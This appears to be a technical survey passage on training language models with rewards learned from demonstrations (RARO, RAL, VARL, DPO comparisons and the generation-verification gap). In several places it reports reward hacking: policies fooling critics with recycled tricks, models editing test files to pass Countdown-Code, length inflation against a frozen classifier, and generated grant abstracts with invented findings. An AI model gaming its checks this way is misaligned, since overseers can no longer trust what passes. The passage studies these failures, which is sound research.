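Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, start from the same obstacle as reinforcement pretraining, a likelihood that sums over every possible reasoning trace. Instead of maximising this likelihood directly, they look for a reward whose best policy would make the expert answers as likely as possible. By the earlier formula for KL-regularised training, the best policy for a reward $r_\phi$ gives answer $a$ to question $q$ the probability $\pi_0(a\mid q)\,e^{r_\phi(a,q)/\beta}/Z_\phi(q)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Its log-likelihood for an expert answer is $\log\pi_0(a\mid q)+r_\phi(a,q)/\beta-\log Z_\phi(q)$. The first term doesn't depend on the reward. Because $Z_\phi$ is the sum of $\pi_0e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ over all answers, the derivative of $\log Z_\phi$ is an average over the policy's own answers. The gradient for the reward's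 parameters is therefore

$$\nabla_\phi L=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big]\Big).$$

Each update raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's answers. In the three-output example, suppose the reward is a separate number for each output and $\beta=1$. The gradient is then the data probabilities minus the policy's probabilities, which is (−0.1, 0, +0.1). Likelihood training has the same gradient, but applies it to the policy's scores instead of the rewards. The updates stop when the policy matches the data.

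The derivation assumes that the policy reaches its optimum after every change to the reward, whereas RARO alternates small steps. The KL penalty is also very weak. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the listed $\beta$ is 0.001, so a 0.01 difference between two answers' rewards would multiply the ratio of their optimal probabilities by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reward stopped changing, little would prevent the policy from concentrating on the highest-scoring answer.

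### A critic that compares two answers

RARO's reward comes from a critic, which is the same language model as the policy but with a different prompt. In the simplest version, the critic receives one answer, writes a reasoning trace and labels the answer "expert" or "policy". If $r_\phi$ is the critic's probability of writing "expert", the gradient above becomes a policy gradient in which the critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The policy gets a reward of 1 when the critic labels its answer "expert", so GRPO can train both roles.

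In this version, the policy's reward becomes noisy as the policy improves, because a critic that can't distinguish the two sources has to guess. The full method instead gives the critic both the expert's and the policy's answers to the same question and allows it to declare a tie. The table shows the rewards for mathematics problems.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
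| Identifies the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Takes the policy's answer for the expert's | 0 | 1 |

A random guess gives the critic an average reward of 0.5, so declaring a tie gives it a higher expected reward unless it has more than a 55 percent chance of being right. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie in around 70 percent of cases.

The comparison makes the critic resemble an answer checker. If the policy's final answer to a mathematics problem matches the expert's, the critic's best verdict is a tie, which gives the policy a reward of 0.6. If the answers differ, the critic must determine which is right. If the critic preferred a wrong answer more than 60 percent of the time, that answer would earn the policy more than a correct one, so RARO depends on a critic that is hard to mislead.

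Cai and colleagues found that the policy could exploit the critic by cycling through a fixed set of tricks. By the time an old trick returned, the critic had trained on newer ones and no longer detected it. They therefore draw half of the critic's training pairs from a replay buffer of all the policy's earlier answers. The policy itself trains only on current samples. Without the buffer, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps. The critic eventually labeled every pair a tie, so every answer got the same reward and the policy had nothing to learn from.

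### RARO against likelihood and an exact checker

The RARO experiments used three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. For the poetry task, GPT-5 wrote a short prompt for each of about 40,000 published poems, then compared the models' poems with the originals. The table gives accuracy or win rate in percent.

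| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Likelihood of the expert answer as reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Exact checker as reward | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO came close to the exact checker on Countdown but was almost nine points behind on DeepMath, where judging an answer often requires solving the problem. On poetry, GPT-5 still preferred the published poem about three times out of four. GPT-5 was the only judge for these win rates, and the results do not measure the poems' variety.

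DeepMath includes reasoning traces, but Cai and colleagues removed them from every method's training data. The supervised baseline was therefore trained on answers alone and learned to answer without showing its reasoning, which may be why supervised training slightly lowered accuracy. On Countdown, RARO solved 33.1 percent of the problems with a limit of 256 tokens and 61.3 percent with a limit of 4,096, while the supervised model solved 40.7 percent at every limit. Most of RARO's advantage comes from learning to search for a solution, which the dataset's answers contain no examples of.

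The likelihood reward resembles the one in RLP. It did better than supervised training on DeepMath but failed on Countdown, and Cai and colleagues suggest that it failed because the starting model's probabilities were too uninformative on that task. The way they implemented the reward may also have hurt its performance. One of the two versions they tried gives the same reward to every trace after which the expert answer has a log-probability below −10. Almost any complete poem would fall below that limit, so this version could hardly have worked for poetry.

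To find out which parts of RARO matter, researchers removed one part at a time and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No ties | 38.6 |
| Critic receives one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, for comparison | 35.7 |

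Each figure has a standard error of almost two points, so the first two losses may be due to chance. Without the replay buffer or the critic's reasoning, RARO did no better than supervised training. A critic that couldn't reason always returned a tie.

The critic learned to judge the quality of an answer as well as its origin. After training, Cai and colleagues used it to run a knockout tournament among 16 of the policy's answers to each DeepMath problem. Because all the answers came from the same source, the critic could improve accuracy only by detecting differences in quality. Accuracy rose from 57.8 percent with one answer to 68.4 percent with 16.

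Each RARO step took 15 to 32 percent longer than a step with the exact checker. RARO also needed more steps to reach similar accuracy on Countdown, because the critic must learn to tell the answers apart before its reward is useful.

### RAL: a separate judge as the only reward

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. The judge is a separate language model that can be larger than the generator. It receives the question and one answer, but never the reasoning trace, and outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The generator's reward is the judge's probability of A, or zero if the output has the wrong format. They train the judge as an ordinary classifier, with cross-entropy, and the generator with GRPO.

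If the judge gives a correct product a probability of 0.6 and a nearly correct one 0.3, the generator receives a graded signal, whereas each RARO verdict yields one of only three rewards. But GRPO discards the scale of these scores. With two samples, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 produce the same weights as 0.9 and 0.1, so small errors by the judge can cause large updates. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) argues that once a trained critic supplies the reward, the key challenge is turning its scores into these weights.

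RAL uses three methods to keep training stable, the last two only in its largest experiment:

- An update gate stops the judge from improving too fast. Training skips the judge's update when its recent accuracy exceeds a threshold, which was 90 percent for multiplication and 75 percent for the other tasks. After a set number of skipped updates (50 in most experiments), the judge trains again regardless.
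- A replay buffer supplies a third of the judge's training examples. It pairs generated answers from the last 500 batches with their references, so that the judge continues to recognise earlier tricks.
- An averaged copy of the judge computes the rewards. After each update, the copy moves 0.5 percent of the way toward the newly trained weights, so it takes about 140 updates to cover half the distance to a new set of weights. This prevents sudden changes in the reward, although it also means that the reward lags behind the generator.

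### Tasks with a hidden answer checker

Bou and colleagues first chose tasks with exact answers and used the checker only for evaluation. One task was multiplying two four-digit numbers. Another, Countdown-Code, asks for a Countdown expression inside a small program. The third asks for a molecule's chemical formula, given its structure in SMILES, a text notation. For example, ethanol is CCO in SMILES and its formula is C2H6O.

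| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Exact checker as reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Judge multiplied by checker | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, smallest judge reported | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, largest judge reported | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

The multiplication and SMILES columns show accuracy. The Countdown-Code column shows the average reward, which includes 0.2 for a readable program that fails, so the share of solved problems is lower than the number shown.

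RAL matched the exact checker on multiplication and Countdown-Code. Its small leads are within the 95 percent confidence intervals, and they may be partly due to RAL having more chances to produce a high score. Bou and colleagues trained it for longer than the baselines and reported each method's best result on the evaluation set.

The supervised results follow the same pattern as RARO's. The supervised models answered without reasoning, so the multiplication model had to write the product of two four-digit numbers with no intermediate steps, and it almost always failed. Supervised training did far better than every reward method on chemical formulas, which mostly require counting atoms. A model can learn to do this from the data alone, without intermediate steps.

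The judge's reward worked better than the exact checker's on the SMILES task, probably because it gave partial credit. When every sampled formula is wrong, a right-or-wrong reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The judge can still score a formula that is off by one hydrogen atom higher than one that is off by ten, and its scores did tend to be higher for formulas closer to the right one.

### Frozen and co-trained judges

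Another experiment tested whether a judge could convey a topic through its reward. The generator's instruction was always to write a plausible research abstract, but the 5,000 reference abstracts all came from medicine and biomedical science. Bou and colleagues compared a co-trained judge with 14 billion parameters and a frozen one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku had two advantages, since it compared each generated abstract with a real one and its prompt stated that the real ones were biomedical.

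With the frozen judge, the reward rose steadily while variety fell. By the end, 125 of 128 abstracts described the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic outside the biomedical domain that Haiku's prompt specified. The two abstracts that Bou and colleagues print in full both received the full reward. They begin with nearly the same sentence and describe a 28-day exposure, but differ in their wording and invented measurements.

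This is the collapse that theory predicts for a fixed reward. A judge that receives one generated abstract at a time may rate each as convincing, but it cannot detect that nearly all of them are about oysters. A co-trained judge can learn to detect the pattern, because a topic that is common among generated abstracts but rare among real ones is evidence that an abstract is generated. With the co-trained judge, the share of biomedical abstracts approached 100 percent. Variety fell at first, then returned to about its starting level.

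The two judges also differed in model, prompt and type of reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) give a closer comparison in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a study of adversarial distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one from its text alone. They report that a student trained against a frozen discriminator was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps, while GAD, their version in which the discriminator trains alongside the student, remained stable for thousands of steps.

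PARED provides the clearest comparison of frozen and refitted rewards, and it shows that the model exploited answer length. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward to eight named properties of an answer, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. A logistic classifier uses these properties, their squares and their products to separate demonstrations from the model's answers, so people can read each property's weight. When the classifier stayed frozen, its weights favoured length. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532, and the classifier scored the model's answers above the demonstrations in about 92 percent of pairs. Refitting the classifier during training kept answers near 648 tokens. Against the original model, the model trained with the refitted classifier won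 85.8 percent of comparisons, and the one trained with the frozen classifier won 58.1 percent. With length removed from the reward, the figures were 84.6 and 83.7 percent, so freezing the classifier then did little harm. People can only partly inspect the reward, because another language model supplies the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

### Grant abstracts

RAL's largest experiment has no answer checker. The generator, which has 32 billion parameters, receives the title of a grant funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and writes an abstract for it. The judge has 235 billion parameters. For evaluation, five language models and a group of people with or studying for a biomedical PhD saw a title with one real and one generated abstract and had to identify the generated one. The table shows how often they chose wrongly, so 50 percent means they could not tell the two apart.

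| Source of the generated abstract | People (%) | Language models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55 | 35 |
| The same generator before training | 44 | at most 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 4 |

The experts did no better than chance against RAL, but RAL accounts for only part of that result. The untrained generator deceived them 44 percent of the time, more often than the frontier models did, which also had no training on grant abstracts. RAL's figure has a margin of error of nine points, and if the untrained generator's margin is similar, the 11-point gain could be due to chance. The results from the language-model judges are much stronger evidence of improvement, but they also show that detectable differences remain. A model given supervised training on the same abstracts hardly deceived these judges at all,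 although it wrote without reasoning first and people did not rate its output.

The results show only how closely the generated abstracts resemble real ones. The generator gets only a title, so it has to invent its preliminary findings. One abstract that all five language models and most of the experts mistook for real reports that a treatment for kidney injury outperformed a named drug in mice. A judge that rewards abstracts for resembling real ones encourages such claims, because successful grant applications contain them. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the generator and the judge real research results in future work.

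Training was also unstable. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell as the generator learned to produce abstracts that it misclassified, then recovered as the judge adapted. The generator's success against the outside evaluators also repeatedly dropped and recovered. The judge remained accurate on older abstracts from the replay buffer, so forgetting alone doesn't explain its drops in accuracy. RARO's rewards oscillated similarly on poetry but not on mathematics. Where many different outputs are acceptable, the judge may keep finding new differences between real and generated text that have little to do with quality.

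### Multiplying the judge by a checker

When an exact checker measures only part of what people want, a discriminator can measure the rest. VARL, by Damani and colleagues, multiplies the two scores, so the reward is the discriminator's probability that the answer is real if the answer passes the check, and zero if it fails. On a bug-fixing task, VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent while keeping edits about as small as those people make, whereas training with the checker alone led the model to rewrite whole programs. In the paper's version of Countdown-Code, a model can cheat by editing the test file. Models trained with the checker after supervised fine-tuning cheated more than 96 percent of the time, even with a KL penalty, compared with 1 percent for VARL. Cheating also appeared in 10 percent of the demonstrations, so the discriminator suppressed a behavior that was in the data but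 that the model heavily overused.

Damani and colleagues also prove a result about the divergence involved. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of human answers and $\pi$ that of the model's correct answers. If the discriminator is optimal, the expected reward is the model's pass rate multiplied by

$$\sum_z\frac{\rho(z)\,\pi(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}=\frac12-\frac14\sum_z\frac{(\rho(z)-\pi(z))^2}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}.$$

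The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. In the three-output example, it is 0.042, and the average reward is 0.489 instead of the maximum of 0.5. Because the reward is a probability, it stays between 0 and 1, unlike the log-ratio reward for reverse KL.

The result gives the value of the expected reward, but the policy gradient treats the discriminator as fixed, so it is not the gradient of that value. Because the reward must equal the objective's derivative, reducing the Vincze–Le Cam divergence would require using the square of the discriminator's probability as the reward. With the probability itself as the reward, each update instead reduces the KL divergence from the data to an even mixture of data and model. Both objectives have the same optimum, so the difference affects the path of training more than its ideal endpoint. This analysis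 assumes an optimal discriminator, which is never exactly achieved in practice.

### How capable the judge must be

Training with a judge and no checker gave different results in VARL and RAL. When Damani and colleagues used only the VARL discriminator's score as the reward, accuracy did not improve on bug fixing and hardly improved on Countdown-Code. With RAL, Bou and colleagues got large gains on their version of Countdown-Code from the judge alone, but their judges were larger and trained for much longer. VARL's discriminator was the same size as its generator, and one pass through the data took fewer than 200 updates. RAL's best result came from a 32-billion-parameter judge training a 1.7-billion-parameter generator for 4,000 steps. Smaller judges reached a plateau or got worse.

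Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, but a judge that only has to identify where an answer came from may rely on its style instead of checking it. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) describes R-AIRL, which discourages this by deliberately inserting errors into expert reasoning traces and using the altered traces as negative examples to train its critic. The best version of R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine settings. RAL relies on the competition between generator and judge. Once the generator has copied the style of the references, style no longer helps the judge, which must find other differences.

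A large judge also starts with information that isn't in the reference answers. A model with 32 billion parameters can do some arithmetic before RAL training begins, and two of RAL's judge prompts describe what makes an answer correct. The multiplication prompt describes the reference as an exact product, and the Countdown-Code prompt lists the rules that a valid expression must follow. The generator may therefore be learning partly from the judge's existing abilities rather than from the examples. A frozen judge of the same size, prompted to check the arithmetic, would help to separate the two explanations, but Bou and colleagues' baselines for these tasks don't include one. The SMILES and grant prompts contain no such rules, so the results on those tasks are better evidence that a judge can learn from examples.

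## Why a reward learned from the same data can help

RAL did far better than supervised fine-tuning at multiplication, although its judge learned from the same answers, so the source of its advantage is not obvious. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) state this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* using the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. Turning a dataset into a reward can only lose information. Sampling from the model does not restore any, because the reward that scores the samples came from the dataset.

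The judge's existing knowledge of arithmetic may explain part of the benefit. It doesn't explain why reward training can also outperform likelihood training when the reward model and the policy start from the same weights and train on the same examples, as Swamy and colleagues found.

### The case for likelihood alone

In *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) argue that adversarial training on text is an indirect way to maximise likelihood. Their distinguisher $f$ scores each output from 0 to 1, with high scores for outputs that look generated. Its advantage is its average score on generated outputs minus its average score on real ones. The critic in shortcut fine-tuning maximises the same difference.

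If a distinguisher $f$ has an advantage of $a$ on the training data, multiplying the model's probability for each output $x$ by $e^{-af(x)}$ and rescaling lowers the average training loss by at least $a^2/2$. In the three-output example, a distinguisher that scores A at 1 and the others at 0 has an advantage of 0.1. Reweighting changes the model's probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.58, 0.32 and 0.11, and the cross-entropy falls from 1.077 to 1.068. Conversely, if a second model has a lower loss and the ratio between the two models' probabilities is bounded, the logarithm of that ratio provides a distinguisher with a positive advantage.

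For whole sentences, the rescaling would require a sum over every possible sentence. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore use a distinguisher that receives a real prefix followed by either the real next token or a generated one, so the sum covers only the vocabulary. They prove that repeating the reweighting until no advantage above $\varepsilon$ remains takes at most $2L_0/(N\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, where $L_0$ is the starting loss for a sequence of $N$ tokens. With a starting loss of 4 per token and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is 800 rounds. When they used SeqGAN's discriminator to reweight its generator in this way, the likelihood improved by at least the predicted amount.

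The argument assumes that the generator can absorb whatever the distinguisher has learned. A neural network can do so by adding the distinguisher to its final layer, but this makes the network larger, and on this argument one might as well train a larger model by likelihood from the start. If the generator is too limited to absorb the distinguisher, the likelihood and distinguisher objectives favor different models. Suppose a model of people's ages must give equal probability to every age from 0 to some maximum. Training by likelihood sets the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person, because any lower maximum would give that age zero probability. About a sixth of the generated people are then 100 or older, which a distinguisher would easily detect. This is Huszár's objection to likelihood in another form.

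The theorem also doesn't cover how a model continues its own text, because its distinguisher is given only real prefixes. It guarantees improvement only on the training data, and it requires a likelihood that is easy to compute, which rules out models with unrecorded reasoning traces. It therefore helps explain why SeqGAN and its successors gained so little, but it does not cover RARO or RAL. The published version of the paper is more cautious than the first, *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*. It turns the title into a question and adds that likelihood is not universally better.

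### When the two routes give the same model

Swamy and colleagues study preference fine-tuning, in which the data consist of pairs of outputs with a label for the better one. The two-stage method first trains a reward model $r$, with the probability of preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ modeled as $\sigma(r(y^+)-r(y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It then trains the policy on the policy's own samples, scored by $r$. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the same formula, replacing $r$ with the policy's log-probabilities relative to a reference model. DPO is an offline method because it uses only the fixed dataset.

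They prove that the two routes produce the same policy if the reward models can represent the same set of functions $\log\pi(y)$ as the policies, and no others. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that fits the preferences best. The best reward model is then $\log\hat\pi$, and maximising that reward plus entropy is the same as minimising the reverse KL to $\hat\pi$, which returns $\hat\pi$. The theorem holds for any amount of data, but it assumes that both stages reach their optimum. A version with a reference model also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy overall.

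Another of their theorems covers SPIN, a method that learns from demonstrations by treating the dataset's answer as preferred and the model's own sample as rejected. A linear version of SPIN has exactly the same expected update as supervised fine-tuning, whatever the model class, because the term for the model's samples is a REINFORCE gradient with a constant reward, which averages to zero.

### A simple judge narrows the search

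In practice, the two routes produced different policies. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. The policy and reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used the same preference data, and both routes used DPO as the optimiser. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline version's, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference data.

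They then changed the experiment to test possible explanations.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline training makes two passes through the data | Online training still wins |
| Online training gets nearly three times as many prompts | Almost no further gain |
| All preference pairs come from one policy, with GPT-4o's labels | An online round still improves the offline model |
| Summaries have only two words | Online training gains about one point at most |
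| The reward is word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-L) | Online training gains nothing |

Swamy and colleagues attribute the benefit to the generation-verification gap, the idea that judging an output is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy must learn which way to turn in every cell. The two-stage method first learns a simple reward that fits the data, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well under that reward. Direct training searches among all policies, including many that would not score well under any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, the two-stage method is equivalent to maximum likelihood restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The reward adds no information beyond the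 data, but it rules out policies that the data alone would leave open.

The reward model in these experiments was about as large as the policy, so it could have represented equally complicated functions. The explanation therefore relies on neural networks, even large ones, tending to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. As evidence that judging summaries is simple, Swamy and colleagues report that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy.

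The last two rows of the table test the hypothesis directly. A two-word summary is nearly as easy to write as to judge. For ROUGE-L, a judge would have to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The gain disappeared in both cases, as predicted, but the results don't rule out other explanations. Two-word summaries also leave less room for improvement, and a reward model that has never seen the reference for a new post may be inaccurate.

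### From preferences to demonstrations

These experiments use preference data, which include rejected outputs. RARO, RAL and the other imitation methods have only good examples, so they must use the model's outputs as negative examples. Swamy and colleagues say that similar arguments apply to supervised fine-tuning, but their experiments do not test this. Extending the explanation to imitation is therefore an inference.

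Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, give this idea some theoretical support. They assume that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a small known set, but that the demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way. Suppose there are two candidate rules, one accepting 10 answers and the other 11, and the demonstrator always gives the only answer they share. If each rule's model spreads its probability evenly over the answers it accepts, maximizing likelihood selects the first rule, because its model gives the shared answer a probability of 1/10 rather than 1/11. If the second rule is the true one, the selected model is wrong nine times in ten, however many demonstrations it is trained on.

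A learner that reasons about the rules would give the shared answer, which is correct either way. Joshi and colleagues' algorithm gives each rule a weight and chooses the answer accepted by the rules with the most total weight. After each demonstration, it discards the rules that reject the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of any remaining rules that reject its own answer. If every demonstration is correct, it makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ mistakes, or 10 for 1,024 rules. With a plain majority vote among the surviving rules, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of rules.

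Likelihood training is optimal when the set of demonstrators is small. Its failure also depends on the goal, since Joshi and colleagues want one good answer rather than a copy of the demonstrator's distribution, which they point out is impossible to obtain under their assumption. Their algorithm also keeps an explicit list of rules, which a neural judge does not.

### Challenges to the gap hypothesis

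Swamy and colleagues also found that reward models built from a policy's log-probabilities ranked held-out pairs less accurately than ordinary reward models. They argue that this is because learning to generate is harder than learning to rank. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute that explanation. They prove that a language model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one while its probability of producing a correct answer rises by only a constant factor. For example, a probability that starts at one in a billion could triple and still be negligible.

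Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The log-probability model ranked 99.3 percent of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for an ordinary reward model, but it never generated a valid route. They attribute the usual weakness of log-probability rewards to their dependence on exact wording. When they paraphrased the answers in another test, the log-probability model's accuracy fell to about 2 percent, while the ordinary reward model still ranked every pair correctly.

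This undermines one piece of evidence for the gap hypothesis but not its main claim. The model that could check routes but not produce them had learned from preference pairs by the direct method, so its failure, if anything, illustrates that judging is easier to learn than generating. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also supports the hypothesis by proving that learning the reward first can take fewer examples than DPO when the true reward depends on only a few features.

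Other results suggest that the judge's ability matters as well as the task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to judge its own answers was no more useful as a reward than the same model with only a prompt. *Aletheia* (2026), which studies models that judge code, reports that online training's lead over DPO shrank from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 at 14 billion. Its reward was not learned from the same data, but the trend suggests that the value of fresh samples also depends on model size.

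### Rare worked solutions

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, offer an explanation that does not depend on a simple judge. Their main task is parity, which means finding the product of a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. A fraction $p$ of the training examples are long and show the running product after each number, while the rest give only the answer. Neural networks learn the running product easily, but learning to produce the answer in one step is believed to take exponentially many examples.

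Likelihood training copies the mixture, so the model writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is $(1+p)/2$, or 62.5 percent at $p=0.25$. If the model always picks the most likely token, its accuracy falls to 50 percent when $p$ is below one third. The most likely first token is the first number of the input, because every long solution and half the short ones begin with it. After that token, the solution continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$, which is less than one half when $p$ is below one third, so the model stops.

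A reward for correctness changes the mixture. In the simplest method, each round trains the model by likelihood on its own correct outputs. Long solutions are always correct and short ones half the time, so the odds of a long solution double:

$$p_{n+1}=\frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}$$

From $p=0.25$, one round gives 0.4, which is already above the threshold. From $p=0.01$, it takes six rounds.

Transformers trained from scratch behaved as the theory predicts. With 50 numbers and $p=0.25$, accuracy was still at chance after likelihood training on about ten million examples. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100 percent with a tiny fraction as many examples, unless it began too early. With $p=0.75$, likelihood training succeeded on its own. Multiplying five-digit numbers gave similar results. For seven-digit numbers with $p=0.1$, however, the model never learned the long method during likelihood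 training, and reinforcement learning failed too. On GSM8K, a Llama model trained on data with only 5 percent worked solutions levelled off below a model trained on full solutions, but reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap.

The reward here is an exact check and was not learned from data. But when a dataset lists the right answer to each question, checking the model's answer against the listed one uses no outside information, so the explanation is still relevant to the puzzle. Reward training makes better use of a method the model has already learned. Part of the improvement comes from how the model generates its output, as in the temperature objection to SeqGAN. Anything that made the model choose the long format would work as well.

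### Choosing the reward by its effect on likelihood

Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, make likelihood the test of a good reward. Their formulation has two levels:

$$\max_r\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta_r}(y\mid x)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad\theta_r=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(\hat y,y)\big]+\lambda H(p_\theta).$$

The inner level trains a policy to produce outputs $\hat y$ that score well against the real $y$, with a bonus for entropy $H$. The outer level adjusts the reward so that the resulting policy gives the real data high probability. MaxRL also aims to maximize likelihood, but the likelihood of correct answers to checkable questions.

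Benechehab and colleagues solve the problem exactly for Gaussian data. With a single output variable and a reward of $-u(\hat y-y)^2$, the best policy has the right mean and a variance of $\lambda/(2u)$. To match the data's variance $\sigma^2$, $u$ must equal $\lambda/(2\sigma^2)$, so the penalty on errors should be smaller when the data are noisier. If $\lambda=1$ and the true variance is 4, $u$ should be $1/8$, while $u=1$ would give a variance of only 0.5. With the right $u$, the inner problem is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the data.

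They tested the idea on two classification datasets and on predicting the movements of a simulated robot. The two robot columns show averages over three datasets, and lower values are better.

| Training | Credit default, accuracy (%) | Poker hands, accuracy (%) | Robot, squared error | Robot, negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 79.8 | 48.6 | 4.74 | 0.56 |
| Plain squared-distance reward | 75.5 | 38.2 | 2.05 | 5.81 |
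| Reward scaled by the data's covariance | 82.0 | 52.4 | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| Reward found by two-level search | – | – | 1.99 | 2.16 |

Tuning the reward recovered much of the likelihood that the plain reward lost, but likelihood training still reached a much higher likelihood. No reward can do better on the training data, because likelihood training selects the policy with the highest likelihood in the same family. The lower squared error comes mostly from rewarding small squared distances, since the plain reward achieved nearly the same error. The gains in classification are more interesting, but they come from a simple linear model on two datasets, and Benechehab and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models.

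### Where the predictions conflict

| Account | A learned reward should help when | The benefit should disappear when |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood is enough | The generator is too limited to absorb the judge | The generator is flexible and its likelihood is easy to compute |
| Simple judge | Judging is simpler than generating | Outputs are very short, the reward is complicated or data are unlimited |
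| Rare worked solutions | The model has learned a reliable method that it seldom uses | Most examples already use that method, or the model never learned it |
| Two-level view | The goal is something other than likelihood, such as squared error | Success means likelihood on the training data |

The accounts based on simple judges and on rare solutions make different predictions for tasks where checking an answer is as hard as producing it. Checking a parity requires computing it, so the gap hypothesis gives little reason to expect that learning a judge first would help. Tsilivis and colleagues' explanation predicts a large benefit if long solutions are more reliable than short ones. RAL succeeded at multiplication, which fits the second prediction better because checking a product takes about as much work as computing it. However, the judge already knew some arithmetic, which complicates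 the comparison. RAL did worse than supervised fine-tuning on chemical formulas, which also fits the second prediction because the model could learn the short route directly on that task.

The summarisation results favour the gap hypothesis. A summary contains no worked solution, so a shortage of long examples can't explain online training's gain of 10 to 12 points. The two-word test doesn't help decide between the explanations, because outputs that short have no room for a worked solution either.

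The two accounts also differ on what data would close the gap. If judging is simpler than generating, a larger dataset should eventually close it whatever the mixture of formats, because enough examples would determine the right output everywhere. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this, and suggest that their dataset was far too small. In the parity experiments, using ten million examples with the same mixture did not help, but raising the share of long solutions above one third removed the need for a reward. An experiment that varied this share and used a judge learned from the same examples would test both predictions, but neither paper includes one.
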